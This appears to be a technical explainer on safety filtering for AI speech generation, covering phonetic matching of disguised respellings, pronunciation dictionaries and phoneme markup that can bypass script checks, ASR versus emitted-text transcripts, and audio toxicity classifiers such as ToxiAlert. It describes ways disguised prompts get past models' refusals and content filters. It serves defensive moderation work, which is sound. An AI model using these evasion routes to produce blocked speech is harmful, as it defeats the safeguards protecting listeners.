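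The remedy is to give a smaller penalty for substituting similar sounds, such as [k] and [g]. The 2020 paper derives its penalties from articulatory features, meaning where and how the mouth produces each sound. Older methods, such as the Soundex family for matching surnames, group similar letters, so two letters either match or they don't. The weighted column below uses made-up penalties: 0.2 for [k]/[g]; 0.3 for the vowels [ey]/[eh]; 0.5 for [l]/[r], [k]/[t] or [ey]/[ay]; and 1 for everything else.

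| Candidate | Phonemes | Plain distance from "lake" | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| layk | [l ey k] | 0 | 0 |
| layg | [l ey g] | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| rake | [r ey k] | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| late | [l ey t] | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| like | [l ay k] | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| cake | [k ey k] | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| leg | [l eh g] | 0.67 | 0.17 |

A threshold of 0.1 now catches both respellings and none of the ordinary words. But the weights also reduce the distance between "leg" and "lake" from 0.67 to 0.17, so a slightly higher threshold would flag "leg" too. The effect of a threshold also depends on length. Without the weights, a threshold of 0.15 allows no difference in a three-phoneme word but one in a seven-phoneme phrase. Loose matching is much safer for longer entries, and the same comparison can screen song lyrics by using the phonemes of a whole line.

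Real disguises are often much further than 0.1 from the words they stand for. Wan and colleagues measured the distance in Pinyin between coded expressions and their meanings, and found an average of 0.30 where the homophones formed a nonsense phrase and 0.49 where they formed a real one. These figures don't transfer directly to English phonemes, and they would be lower if the measure ignored tone. Still, a threshold of 0.49 in the plain version would match "lake" with almost any three-phoneme word that shares two of its sounds in the same places. No threshold will catch most disguises without also matching ordinary words, so a match is better treated as a candidate for further checking than as proof of a disguise.

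To match "I scream" with "ice cream", the matcher has to ignore word boundaries, joining the script into one sequence and looking for the blocked phrase anywhere inside it. In the formula, this means setting D(0, j) to 0 wherever a match may begin, taking the lowest value in the last row and dividing by the length of the blocked phrase. But "play cards" [p l ey k aa r d z] contains [l ey k], so it would count as a perfect match for "lake". A sensible restriction is to require a match to begin and end at a word boundary but let it ignore any boundaries in between. "I scream" then still matches "ice cream", and "play cards" no longer matches "lake". The matcher will miss some disguises, but without the restriction short entries would match very often.

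In the last step, the filter replaces the matched word in the sentence with each candidate. "We swam in the layk" becomes "We swam in the lake", which makes sense, but "She baked a cake" becomes "She baked a lake", which doesn't, so the filter can drop that match. A language model can compare the readings by estimating how probable each one is. A judge then applies the ordinary policy to the recovered sentence. Given the Pinyin experiment, it makes sense to give the judge the original text and the phonemes as well.

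Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHISH in MESH*, built pronunciation into the classifier itself. Their design for detecting Korean hate speech adds a layer to each block of a language model so that the model uses the phoneme sequence as well as the text. They trained it only on plain comments, then tested it on comments with some syllables replaced by similar-sounding ones. At the heaviest level of replacement in one test, the phoneme layer raised a RoBERTa model's F1 from 52.4 to 70.1. KCBERT, a model pretrained largely on online comments and news, rose only from 73.4 to 74.9. KCBERT gained more on unaltered comments, from 76.2 to 80.8, so some of the benefit may come from the extra layers and be unrelated to disguises. The design's advantage is that it can be trained without collecting disguised text.

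### Preparing sound-alikes in advance

A service can also generate respellings before anyone uses them. *Lost in Translation* (Valentim, Drago and colleagues, 2023) describes Sound-squatter, a system built to defend against sound-squatting, in which a fraudster registers a web address that sounds like a well-known one. Sound-squatter converts a name to phonemes, and a neural network then turns the phonemes back into letters. The program keeps several likely options at each letter, so one pronunciation yields many spellings. It produces "I", "aye" and "ai" from "eye", for example. It can also respell a word for speakers of another language. It turns the American pronunciation of "water" into "warères" for French, which isn't a French word but sounds similar.

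The researchers tested Sound-squatter on 6,000 pronunciations in American English, British English and French, all with more than one known spelling. It generated about seven candidates for each and recovered 77.86% of the known homophones. They then generated sound-alikes of popular web addresses and looked for them in a public record of security certificates, which most websites need. About 6.5% of the candidates were in use. Some of those will be honest businesses with similar names, so the result is a list of sites to investigate.

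A speech filter could use generated spellings in the same way, as extra entries for a word list or as test cases for a phonetic matcher. Someone would have to remove ordinary words first, or a service that blocked "eye" would also block "I". The list would also be incomplete, because Sound-squatter missed more than a fifth of known homophones.

Another option is to collect the spellings people actually use. Nepali speakers who write in Latin letters spell the same word in many ways. *LipiMix* (2026), a project to convert such text into Devanagari, includes a dictionary that maps 92,762 spelling variants to 15,651 base forms, about six each. A filter could use a dictionary like this to standardise the spelling of a text before searching it. This variety also makes odd spelling weak evidence of evasion in languages that people write informally in Latin letters.

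### Fields outside the script

All of these methods fail if the filter checks only the script and the service accepts other instructions about what to say, as many do. Telnyx's *Pronunciation Dictionaries*, a guide to the company's speech service, explains that customers can upload up to 100 entries that change how words are spoken. The service applies them automatically without changing the customer's text. In Telnyx's example, the text contains "ASAP" and the voice says "as soon as possible". ElevenLabs, another speech company, lets customers upload several dictionary files at once. Microsoft has customers upload a lexicon file and refer to it in the request, so the request itself doesn't contain the pronunciations.

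The text can also include pronunciation instructions as markup. According to AWS's *Using phonetic pronunciation*, a phoneme tag makes Amazon Polly use the phonetic symbols in the tag instead of the written word's standard pronunciation. A filter that strips out markup before checking the text discards the symbols that determine how the word sounds.

Most people use custom pronunciations for good reasons. W3C's *Pronunciation Lexicon Specification*, a web standard, mentions surnames and business names. Banning custom pronunciations would mainly hurt people whose names an engine mispronounces. It is better to apply the dictionary and the tags to the script, then check the result as both text and phonemes. Checking a dictionary only when the customer uploads it isn't enough, because an entry can be harmless until it is used with a particular script. The filter also has to follow the chosen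 model's rules. Some ElevenLabs models skip phoneme tags in dictionaries and use their default pronunciation, so the same request can produce different words on different models.

Style instructions need checking too. W3C's *Speech Synthesis Markup Language Specification* defines markup for setting volume, pitch and speaking rate as well as pronunciation, and some newer engines take a description of the delivery in plain English. A judge should get the script and the instruction together, because "nice work" and "say this with contempt" may each pass separately. A language model can assess a description in words more easily than a list of pitch and rate settings.

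### What the check costs and where it stops

Phonetic matching needs very little computing. Comparing a script of 1,000 phonemes with 700 blocked words of five phonemes each takes about 3.5 million small steps, which an ordinary processor finishes in a fraction of a second. A language-model judge is slower and more expensive. The service can reserve it for scripts in which a faster method has found a suspicious word, but the judge will then not review insinuation that contains no such word. A blocked script uses no synthesis time, and nobody hears any of it. The service can also show the user which word caused the block, so someone with an innocent reason can rephrase or appeal.

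However, the filter's phonemes only predict how the engine will pronounce the text. The prediction may be wrong for an unfamiliar spelling, especially if the engine has no phoneme step that the filter can copy. The script also does not determine the delivery, so a voice can sound threatening even when the user has given no style instruction.

The prompt check is weakest in a conversational system, which speaks its own reply rather than the user's text. A user who asks which body of water lies beside Geneva has typed nothing that looks or sounds like "lake", but the reply will almost certainly contain the word.

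## Checking the transcript

A transcript check can catch the answer about Geneva because it examines the words the system speaks rather than those the user typed. The transcript can come from text the model emits or from automatic speech recognition (ASR). These sources tend to fail on different words, so a filter that uses only one has predictable gaps.

### One clip, two transcripts

Suppose the service blocks the words "lake" and "tarn" (a small mountain lake). A user types "We camped at the tarn beside the layk" and asks an audio-language model to read it aloud. The voice says [t aa r n] and [l ey k], so a listener hears both blocked words.

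| Source | Text | "tarn" | "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted text | We camped at the tarn beside the layk | Found | Missed |
| ASR transcript | We camped at the barn beside the lake | Missed | Found |

The clip is invented, but both errors have known causes. The model copied the user's odd spelling into its emitted text, so a word list finds nothing wrong with "layk". ASR never sees the user's spelling. In the classic design, it looks for the sentence W that makes this product as large as possible, where A is the sound:

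P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. "Lake" and "layk" fit the sound equally well, but "layk" is not a word, so the transcript will contain "lake" instead of the disguised spelling. "Barn" fits the sound of "tarn" a little less well than "tarn" itself but is far more common, so the system can transcribe "tarn" as "barn". Many current systems combine both factors in one neural network, and they still favour common words.

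In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), an ASR system correctly transcribed "teased", but a language model meant to correct the transcript changed it to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only seven times. Blocked words are often rare in training data too, so ASR may replace some of them with more common words.

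### When the speech departs from the emitted text

In Qwen3-Omni and the model that *Ming-Omni* (2025) describes, the component that produces the speech receives both the emitted text and information about the user's input, so both influence the audio.

*OmniACBench* (2026) tested whether eight models, including Qwen3-Omni, could speak a given script in a manner that suited the context. The models often failed to reproduce the script at all. The benchmark compares the speech with the script, not with the emitted text, so the error could have arisen in either the text or the speech, but developers can't assume that a model will speak the words it was given. *OmniVinci* (2025), which presents another model of this kind, reported low word error rates for chained pipelines, which finish the text and then pass it to a separate speech engine. Models that generate speech codes step by step were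 competitive but varied more. Emitted text is probably the most reliable guide to the speech in a chained pipeline, because the speech engine uses it as the script.

A filter has to check the text from the same run that produced the audio, because a separate text-only answer from the model could be quite different. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gave two models, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, the same spoken questions with speech output on and off. The text they wrote alongside speech contained substantially fewer correct answers than their text-only replies.

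ASR avoids these problems because it transcribes the audio the listener will hear. It also works for a dedicated TTS engine, which outputs no text.

### What ASR leaves out

ASR services edit what they transcribe, often without telling the customer. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services and found that most removed filler words such as "um" and the fragments of unfinished words. Some also removed repeated words. Six people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, said they preferred the tidiest version, so these defaults may suit readers. They suit a filter less well because a service that removes repetition could also remove it where it is intentional, turning "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" into "Twinkle, little star", and repetition can be part of what makes speech abusive.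 A filter should use the most literal transcript the service offers.

Some systems remove the words a filter checks for. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) describes an ASR model trained to mask hateful words as it transcribes. The model masked some harmless words and left some hateful ones visible. A moderation tool that receives a masked transcript can detect that words are missing but has to infer what they were.

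### Measured on disguised speech

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, tested both sources of transcript as defences. They had GPT-4o-mini-audio, an OpenAI audio-language model, speak sentences from a dataset of harassment and hate, using several kinds of disguise that can get past a model's refusals. They then gave the transcripts to OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content.

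The tool flagged at least 66% of the harmful clips for every kind of disguise when it checked transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. When it checked the emitted text instead, it flagged between 57% and 93%, depending on the disguise.

The second range is not clearly higher. Its lower end is below 66%, and the 93% comes from a test where the provider first reversed the disguise. Without that step, the tool flagged 72% of clips with the same disguise, and its best result on any disguise was 85%. ASR did better on average harmfulness scores. For all five disguises, the Whisper transcripts scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher than the unrepaired emitted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that ASR restored some of the ordinary words.

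Chen and colleagues still recommend checking emitted text, because the provider can do it before releasing the audio. In their set-up, platforms run ASR on finished recordings, which someone may already have altered to mislead it. Outsiders can't alter unreleased audio, but this advantage comes from the timing of the check, and a provider could also run ASR before release.

Using emitted text does save transcription time, because the provider needs only the text check. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts transcription with a small version of Whisper at 180 to 220 milliseconds and the text check at another 50 to 100.

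All these detection rates come from one older model and one dataset. The experiment included no harmless clips, so it can't show how many false alarms either method would raise.

### Unsafe words nobody said

The best evidence on false alarms comes from children's videos. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected 7,013 videos from 24 children's YouTube channels and obtained transcripts from YouTube's and Amazon's ASR services. They searched the transcripts for 1,301 words considered unsuitable for children. According to the paper's figures for each channel, about 39% of the YouTube transcripts and 52% of the Amazon transcripts contained at least one.

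Some of these words were actually spoken, but innocently, such as "ho" in a video about Santa Claus. The researchers therefore chose 16 words that are unambiguously inappropriate. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of the 16 in a transcript from either service. Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages in which a transcript contained one of five such words, and the word was not spoken in any of them. In one video, for example, "crab" was transcribed as "crap". Likely causes included music, songs, baby talk and non-native speakers.

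By the paper's count, the 16 words appeared 813 times in Amazon's transcripts and 57 times in YouTube's transcripts of the same videos. Changing only the ASR system could therefore change the number of false alarms more than tenfold. Ignoring low-confidence words wouldn't have solved the problem, because Amazon's service gave many of the wrong words high confidence scores.

Ramesh and colleagues also tried to repair the transcripts. They listed words that resembled each unsafe word and had a language model choose the one that best fitted the sentence. The best version restored the right word in 25% of the Amazon errors and 28% of the YouTube errors. The right word was among the top five suggestions in about 40% of cases, which would be more useful to a human reviewer than to an automatic filter. Like ASR, language models can also introduce unsuitable words, and the top suggestion was one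 about 15% of the time.

These are 2022 results for difficult audio. A synthetic voice reading a script is usually much clearer than a toddler singing over music, so it should cause fewer errors. But a service that generates songs or children's voices could have the same problem.

### Sentences nobody said

When an ASR system gets a word wrong, the wrong word usually sounds similar to the right one. Some systems also produce whole sentences with no basis in the audio, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia. Whisper's transcripts contained hallucinated text for 1.4% of the recordings. In one, a speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, and the transcript added instructions for softened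 butter in a mixing bowl.

Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes about groups of people. If a moderation tool flagged all of those, it would raise about 27 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless clips. The false alarms would outnumber the harmful clips by more than two to one if one clip in 1,000 were harmful.

Whisper has improved since then. When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023 on the 187 recordings that had led Whisper to invent text, only 12 still did. They found no comparable inventions in transcripts of the same recordings from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. Mei and colleagues transcribed 6,185 recordings in October 2023. They confirmed invented text in 56 of the Whisper transcripts (0.9%, which they treat as a minimum) and found none in those from the five other services.

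Pauses seem to be part of the cause. In the 2023 recordings, people with aphasia were silent for 41% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers, and their recordings produced more inventions (1.7% against 1.2%). The problem is much worse when a clip contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) tested Whisper on recordings of noises and natural sounds. For the large-v3 version, 40.3% of the transcripts contained text, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports text in 86.88% of cases with the same version but different recordings. The rate evidently depends heavily on the audio, so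 neither figure would predict the rate for a speech generator's sighs, laughter and background music.

Much of the text Whisper produces for such clips is harmless, such as "thank you" or the closing words of a video. Barański and colleagues collected the most common phrases so that a program can delete them, although it would also delete a real "thank you". Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations while it ran, which cut the rate from 86.88% to 27.33% but made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. A simpler precaution is to run a voice detector first and ignore any ASR text where the detector finds no voice.

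Replacing Whisper with another ASR model may not remove the defect. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained other models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and that those models can inherit its faults.

### Voices that ASR transcribes badly

The usual measure of ASR accuracy is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the speaker said. The camping clip has eight words and one error ("barn" for "tarn"), so its rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. A transcript can therefore have a low error rate and still lack the one word a filter needs.

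Transcription error rates differ greatly between groups of speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 audio snippets from each group, matched for age, gender and length. The average error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the systems were struggling with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

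Those systems are old, but newer ones haven't closed the gap. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared ASR models released between 2021 and 2025 and found that they still transcribed minority English accents less accurately than standard ones. Mei and colleagues found that all six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for other speakers, though their transcripts date from 2023.

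Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied how two features of the dialect affect transcription errors, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers and five ASR models. Shortening a final consonant, as when "test" sounds like "tes'", mostly affected the transcription of that one word and had little effect on the error rate for the whole utterance. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. For a filter that looks for particular words, the shortened consonants may be the more serious problem, and an overall error rate would barely reveal it.

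All of these studies used human speakers. A speech generator's default voice probably resembles the speech that ASR handles best, but many services also offer regional accents or copy a customer's own voice. If ASR makes more mistakes with those voices, the filter will probably miss more harmful speech and block more harmless speech.

How much these errors affect a moderation system as a whole is less clear. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) reports results from a video and live-streaming platform with data from more than 100 regions. It uses PR-AUC, which summarises how well a system balances misses against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A system that used ASR transcripts and other information about each video scored 0.447 on one set of rules and 0.559 on another. Replacing the transcript with the audio, before any further training of the audio model, raised the first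 score by 0.041 and the second by only 0.003. The comparison can't separate the effect of transcription errors from that of losing tone and background sound, but the small second gain suggests that poor transcripts were not the main weakness under the second set of rules.

### Using both transcripts

The two sources tend to miss different things, so using both could catch more harmful clips. At the lowest detection rates that Chen and colleagues measured, moderation missed 34% of the harmful clips when it used ASR transcripts and 43% when it used the emitted text. Checking both would miss only about 15% (0.34 × 0.43) if the misses were independent, but 34%, the same as ASR alone, if they overlapped completely. The actual figure is probably in between, because the same moderation tool judged both transcripts and would repeat its own mistakes. Blocking a clip whenever either transcript looked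 harmful would also produce more false alarms.

Comparing the transcripts gives the filter more information than judging them separately. Ramesh and colleagues used a simple measure of agreement between two ASR services, which works here too:

agreement = words that occur equally often in both transcripts / different words in either transcript

In the camping clip, the two transcripts contain nine different words between them, and five of these ("we", "camped", "at", "the" and "beside") occur equally often in both, so the agreement is 5/9, or 0.56. If the filter first converts both transcripts to phonemes, "layk" and "lake" count as the same word, and the agreement rises to 6/8, or 0.75, with only "tarn" and "barn" still differing.

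This step separates two kinds of disagreement between the transcripts. When the spelling differs but the phonemes match, the filter can check the ordinary spelling as usual. When the phonemes differ too, either ASR has made a mistake or the audio contains something that isn't in the emitted text, and the two transcripts alone aren't enough to determine which.

| Emitted text | ASR transcript | Do the phonemes match? | Response |
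|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Yes | Pass to any remaining checks |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes or no | Block |
| Harmless | Harmful | Yes | Judge the sentence in ordinary spelling |
| One harmful, one harmless | | No | Run a second ASR system or send for review |
| Harmless | Harmless | No, over a long stretch | Look for missing or added speech |

The last row matters for cases like the shopping assistant whose transcript stopped while its voice continued. The difference in length between the two transcripts shows that something has gone wrong, even if neither contains a forbidden word. But the filter should ignore small differences, or ordinary ASR errors would fill the review queue.

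A second ASR system is especially useful for catching invented sentences. Koenecke and colleagues found their examples by running Whisper twice and looking for passages that changed, because the inventions often differed between runs. But this method misses inventions that are the same both times. A system from another developer is a better check, provided it wasn't trained on the first system's output.

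The comparison works best when ASR errors resemble the sound. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) distinguishes errors that keep the sound but use the wrong written form from "semantic-drift" errors, in which the system writes fluent words that sound nothing like the speech. A phonetic matcher can recover from the first kind but not the second. The paper's training method shifted errors towards the first kind in all 15 Mandarin and Japanese comparisons. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) had an English system predict the phonemes before the words, and its errors then tended to be more phonetically plausible, especially for rare words. A developer choosing an ASR system for a filter should look for errors that preserve the sound, as well as a low error rate.

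### Keeping more than one guess

An ASR system usually considers several possible sentences and returns only the most likely one, though many systems can return the others too. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, kept the five best candidates and asked a language model either to choose one or to write a corrected version. A safety filter can check all the candidates instead of choosing one.

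For the camping clip, suppose the system gives these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| We camped at the barn beside the lake | 0.55 |
| We camped at the tarn beside the lake | 0.35 |
| We camped at the bar beside the lake | 0.10 |

The estimated probability that the voice said a word is the sum of the probabilities of all the candidates that contain it, so it is 1 for "lake" and 0.35 for "tarn". The usual transcript would have left out "tarn". A filter that sends any word with a probability above 0.2 for review would catch it. The emitted text also contains "tarn", which would greatly strengthen the evidence that the voice said it.

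The threshold should be set carefully, and a low-ranked candidate alone should not be enough to block a clip. A blocked word that sounds like a common one will appear somewhere in the list for many harmless clips. For example, "crap" would often be listed when the speaker says "crab". The probabilities may also be wrong, as they were for the children's videos, where nonexistent words received high confidence scores.

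Having a language model correct the transcript before the check can introduce many errors. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), an ASR system had a character error rate of 5.06% on Mandarin speech, and a language model with simple instructions to correct the text raised it to 53.10%, mostly by adding words. The share of nouns transcribed correctly fell from 79% to 55%. With extra steps that found likely errors first and verified each correction, the error rate was 4.69%, slightly lower than with no correction. Giving the language model the ASR system's confidence scores can also help, and in the earlier example it then left "teased" unchanged. Still, the gains are small, and a filter should always check the original transcript as well. Developers can instead train the text filter on imperfect transcripts so that it adapts to ASR's mistakes.

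Sending disagreements to a person is practical for an audiobook, but in a live conversation the listener won't wait. The service could instead drop the disputed sentence and have the model phrase its answer differently. If the sentence was harmless, the user would have a short delay.

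## Checking the sound itself

The way a sentence is spoken can make it threatening, and only an acoustic check can detect this. For example, "We'll see you at the lake" can confirm a picnic, but it can also frighten someone when spoken slowly in a low, flat voice.

Tone is only part of what a transcript leaves out.

| In the sound | Harmless words it can come with | What decides whether it is harmful |
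|---|---|---|
| Contempt | "Nice work" | The tone and the person addressed |
| Menace | "We'll see you at the lake" | The tone and the situation |
| Sexualised delivery | A weather forecast | The tone and the audience |
| A child's voice | A bedtime story | The words, since the voice alone is harmless |
| A public figure's voice | "The bridge is closed tomorrow" | The words, and whether the person agreed |
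| A non-speech sound, such as a scream | None | The setting, since a radio play may need one |

A service can rarely tell whether speech is harmful from the sound alone. If it blocked every child's voice, for example, it would also block its children's audiobooks, so it needs to check the words too.

### Recordings chosen for their words

A classifier learns to detect contempt or menace by training on recordings that people have labelled. Early collections contained very little speech whose harm depended on tone, because researchers used text to find the recordings.

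Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) built *DeToxy*, the first public collection of English speech labelled for toxicity. They defined toxic speech as rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion. They used a text classifier to choose existing speech collections with enough toxic transcripts, and three annotators then labelled the utterances using both transcript and audio. On DeToxy-B, a balanced subset of about 20,000 clips, a classifier trained directly on the sound had an F1 of 0.877, compared with 0.744 for the best pipeline using ASR transcripts.

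A text classifier given transcripts written by people scored 0.934, beating the sound classifier. The ASR systems had word error rates of 27% to 43% on this material, so the sound classifier's advantage over text classifiers that used ASR transcripts probably came from avoiding those errors rather than from using tone.

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 30 languages and asked annotators where the toxicity came from. They could name specific words or choose a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. But text classifiers had again selected many of the clips, which the researchers acknowledge may bias the collection towards toxic words. The MuTox classifier performed about equally well on sound and on transcripts, with average AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic clip above a random harmless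 one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In English, it did much worse on sound (0.63) than on transcripts (0.75).

Sound may be more useful for avoiding false alarms. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox and compared versions of its classifier with and without audio. The transcript-only version raised more false alarms when a clip mentioned a group, such as women or Muslims. With audio, clips that mentioned a group had a lower false alarm rate overall than clips that didn't, although the rate was still higher for clips that mentioned Black or white people. Correcting the transcripts by hand made almost no difference to these errors. The audio version caught fewer toxic clips than the transcript-only version, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

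*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what tone adds, using 52,062 clips of real Mandarin speech. The researchers marked whether the toxicity came from particular words or from an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone, then trained classifiers on different kinds of information.

| Information given to the classifier | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Emotion in the voice | 48.0 |
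| Transcript | 57.5 |
| General features of the sound | 60.9 |
| Transcript and emotion | 62.5 |
| All three | 64.2 |

About 32% of the test clips were toxic, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 48.6. Emotion alone did no better, but adding emotion and the other sound features to the transcript raised the score by 6.7 points. A text classifier had cut 770,000 clips to 52,000 before anyone listened, which probably removed most of the polite sentences spoken with menace. The collection has only about 560 clips with a threatening tone, and the transcript classifier had the best F1 on those.

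### ToxiAlert-Bench

In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) set out to collect examples of the harm these methods leave out. Their dataset, ToxiAlert-Bench, contains 32,561 English clips (about 61 hours), with a label for the source of any toxicity.

| Source of the toxicity | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
| Delivery only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| None | 16,329 |

The real recordings come from eight speech collections. Two audio models screened 296,717 recordings, GPT-4o turned the models' descriptions into suggested labels, and people reviewed the results. To get more examples of toxic delivery, the researchers had GPT-4o write sentences that suggested horror, sarcasm or sexual tension without explicit language, and had DubbingX, a TTS engine with a choice of character voices, speak them. Two experts then labelled every clip independently and resolved their disagreements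 by discussion.

The classifier, ToxiAlert, uses wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that turns a waveform into a numerical description of each short slice of sound. Two smaller networks, called heads, use these descriptions. The source head estimates separately how likely the words and the delivery are to be toxic. The category head labels the speech as "safe" or as one of seven toxic categories, such as sarcasm, discrimination and violence.

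Ba and colleagues trained the source head first, using the three categories that contain delivery-only clips (sarcasm, horror and sexual content) and some safe speech. They then froze it and trained the category head. In the last stage they trained both together to minimise a combined error:

L = 0.2 × L(source) + 0.8 × L(category)

The researchers weight the category error four times as heavily as the source error because they treat source identification as a supporting task. Source identification seems to help, since accuracy across the eight categories fell from 80.0% to 75.0% when they removed the source head.

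On the 6,519 test clips, ToxiAlert identified toxic delivery far better than three general models.

| Model | F1, delivery | Accuracy, delivery | F1, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 83.3 | 91.2% | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6 | 69.5% | 42.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.8 | 71.8% | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.3 | 71.5% | 27.3 |

The accuracy column explains GPT-4o Audio's strange score. About 28.5% of clips have toxic delivery, with or without toxic words, so a model that never attributed harm to delivery would be right about 71.5% of the time. GPT-4o Audio almost never attributed harm to delivery. This fits the earlier evidence that some speech models make little use of tone even when their internal data contain it.

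All three general models are now old, and they had only a written prompt to guide them, whereas ToxiAlert had trained on 22,787 clips from the same dataset. When the researchers trained the older DeToxy classifier on those clips too, it distinguished toxic from safe clips with 85.7% accuracy, compared with ToxiAlert's 86.3%. On that simpler task, the training data evidently mattered much more than the two heads. But DeToxy can't identify the source.

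### What ToxiAlert may have learned

Most of the delivery-only clips are synthetic. DubbingX produced 6,408 toxic clips, all intended to sound toxic while using harmless words. If the experts left all of them in the delivery-only group, these synthetic clips make up 95% of it, and only 320 clips come from real people. Based on the published totals, the synthetic share could be lower, but not below about 66%.

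A classifier could therefore score well by learning something about DubbingX. Ba and colleagues added 6,408 safe clips from the same engine to keep a classifier from simply labelling all synthetic speech as toxic. But they chose character voices that were likely to sound toxic, so a classifier could learn to recognise the characters instead. GPT-4o also wrote the toxic sentences around themes such as dread, and the safe ones from neutral or benign prompts. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in ToxiAlert had already learned to transcribe English, so it may recognise those themes from the words.

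Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. F1 can be written in terms of correct detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Across the whole dataset, 9,279 clips have toxic delivery. If 6,408 of these are synthetic, the other 2,871 are real. A classifier that sorted the DubbingX clips perfectly but never flagged a real clip would then have an F1 of 12,816 / (12,816 + 2,871), or 81.7 out of 100, compared with ToxiAlert's 83.3.

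ToxiAlert's accuracy and F1 together imply that it missed about 420 of the roughly 1,860 test clips with toxic delivery. About 575 of the 1,860 were real recordings, so it caught some real clips even if every miss was a real one. Its category accuracy on delivery-only clips, nearly all of them synthetic, was between 92% and 98%. If the source head did similarly well on those clips, most of the 420 misses were real recordings, and ToxiAlert missed more than half of the real clips with toxic delivery.

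The accuracy for each category points the same way.

| Category | Synthetic share | ToxiAlert | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 83% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Sarcasm | 76% | 81.1% | 53.0% |
| Sexual content | 63% | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Violence and harm | 0% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| Political and ideological sensitivity | 0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
| Mental health and risk behaviour | 0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
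| Discrimination | 0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |

ToxiAlert did best in the three categories with synthetic clips. It scored lower on violence and harm, which has more clips than any other toxic category, so a shortage of examples can't explain the lower score. Horror and sarcasm may be easier to hear. Checking this would require testing the classifier on other speech engines and on actors, with the same voice reading the same sentence in a harmless and a harmful way.

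Relying on one engine is less of a problem for a provider that trains a filter on its own engine's output, but the filter may still fail when the provider adds a new voice.

### Is sarcasm a harm?

Sarcasm and horror account for 71% of the delivery-only clips. Under ToxiAlert's labels, a comedian's remark or an expressive reading of a ghost story can count as toxic. An audiobook company that used these labels as its policy would have trouble publishing some fiction. Luo and colleagues also include sarcasm in their definition of toxic speech, but they say it often degrades or mocks its target, which is closer to what a service might want to block.

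This complicates the comparison with the general models. For source identification, they first had to classify each clip as harmful or not, so a model that detected a spooky voice but classified it as harmless would count as having missed it. When another prompt listed sarcasm and horror among the possible categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified more than half the clips in each, which suggests that it detects more than its delivery F1 of 19.6 implies. GPT-4o Audio correctly classified only 27% of the sarcasm clips and 12% of the horror clips, so disagreement over what counts as harmful doesn't explain all of its misses.

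Ba and colleagues also ran an outside test on 2,035 clips from DeToxy-B.

| Model | Toxic clips caught | Harmless clips flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 81% | 36% | 55.8 |
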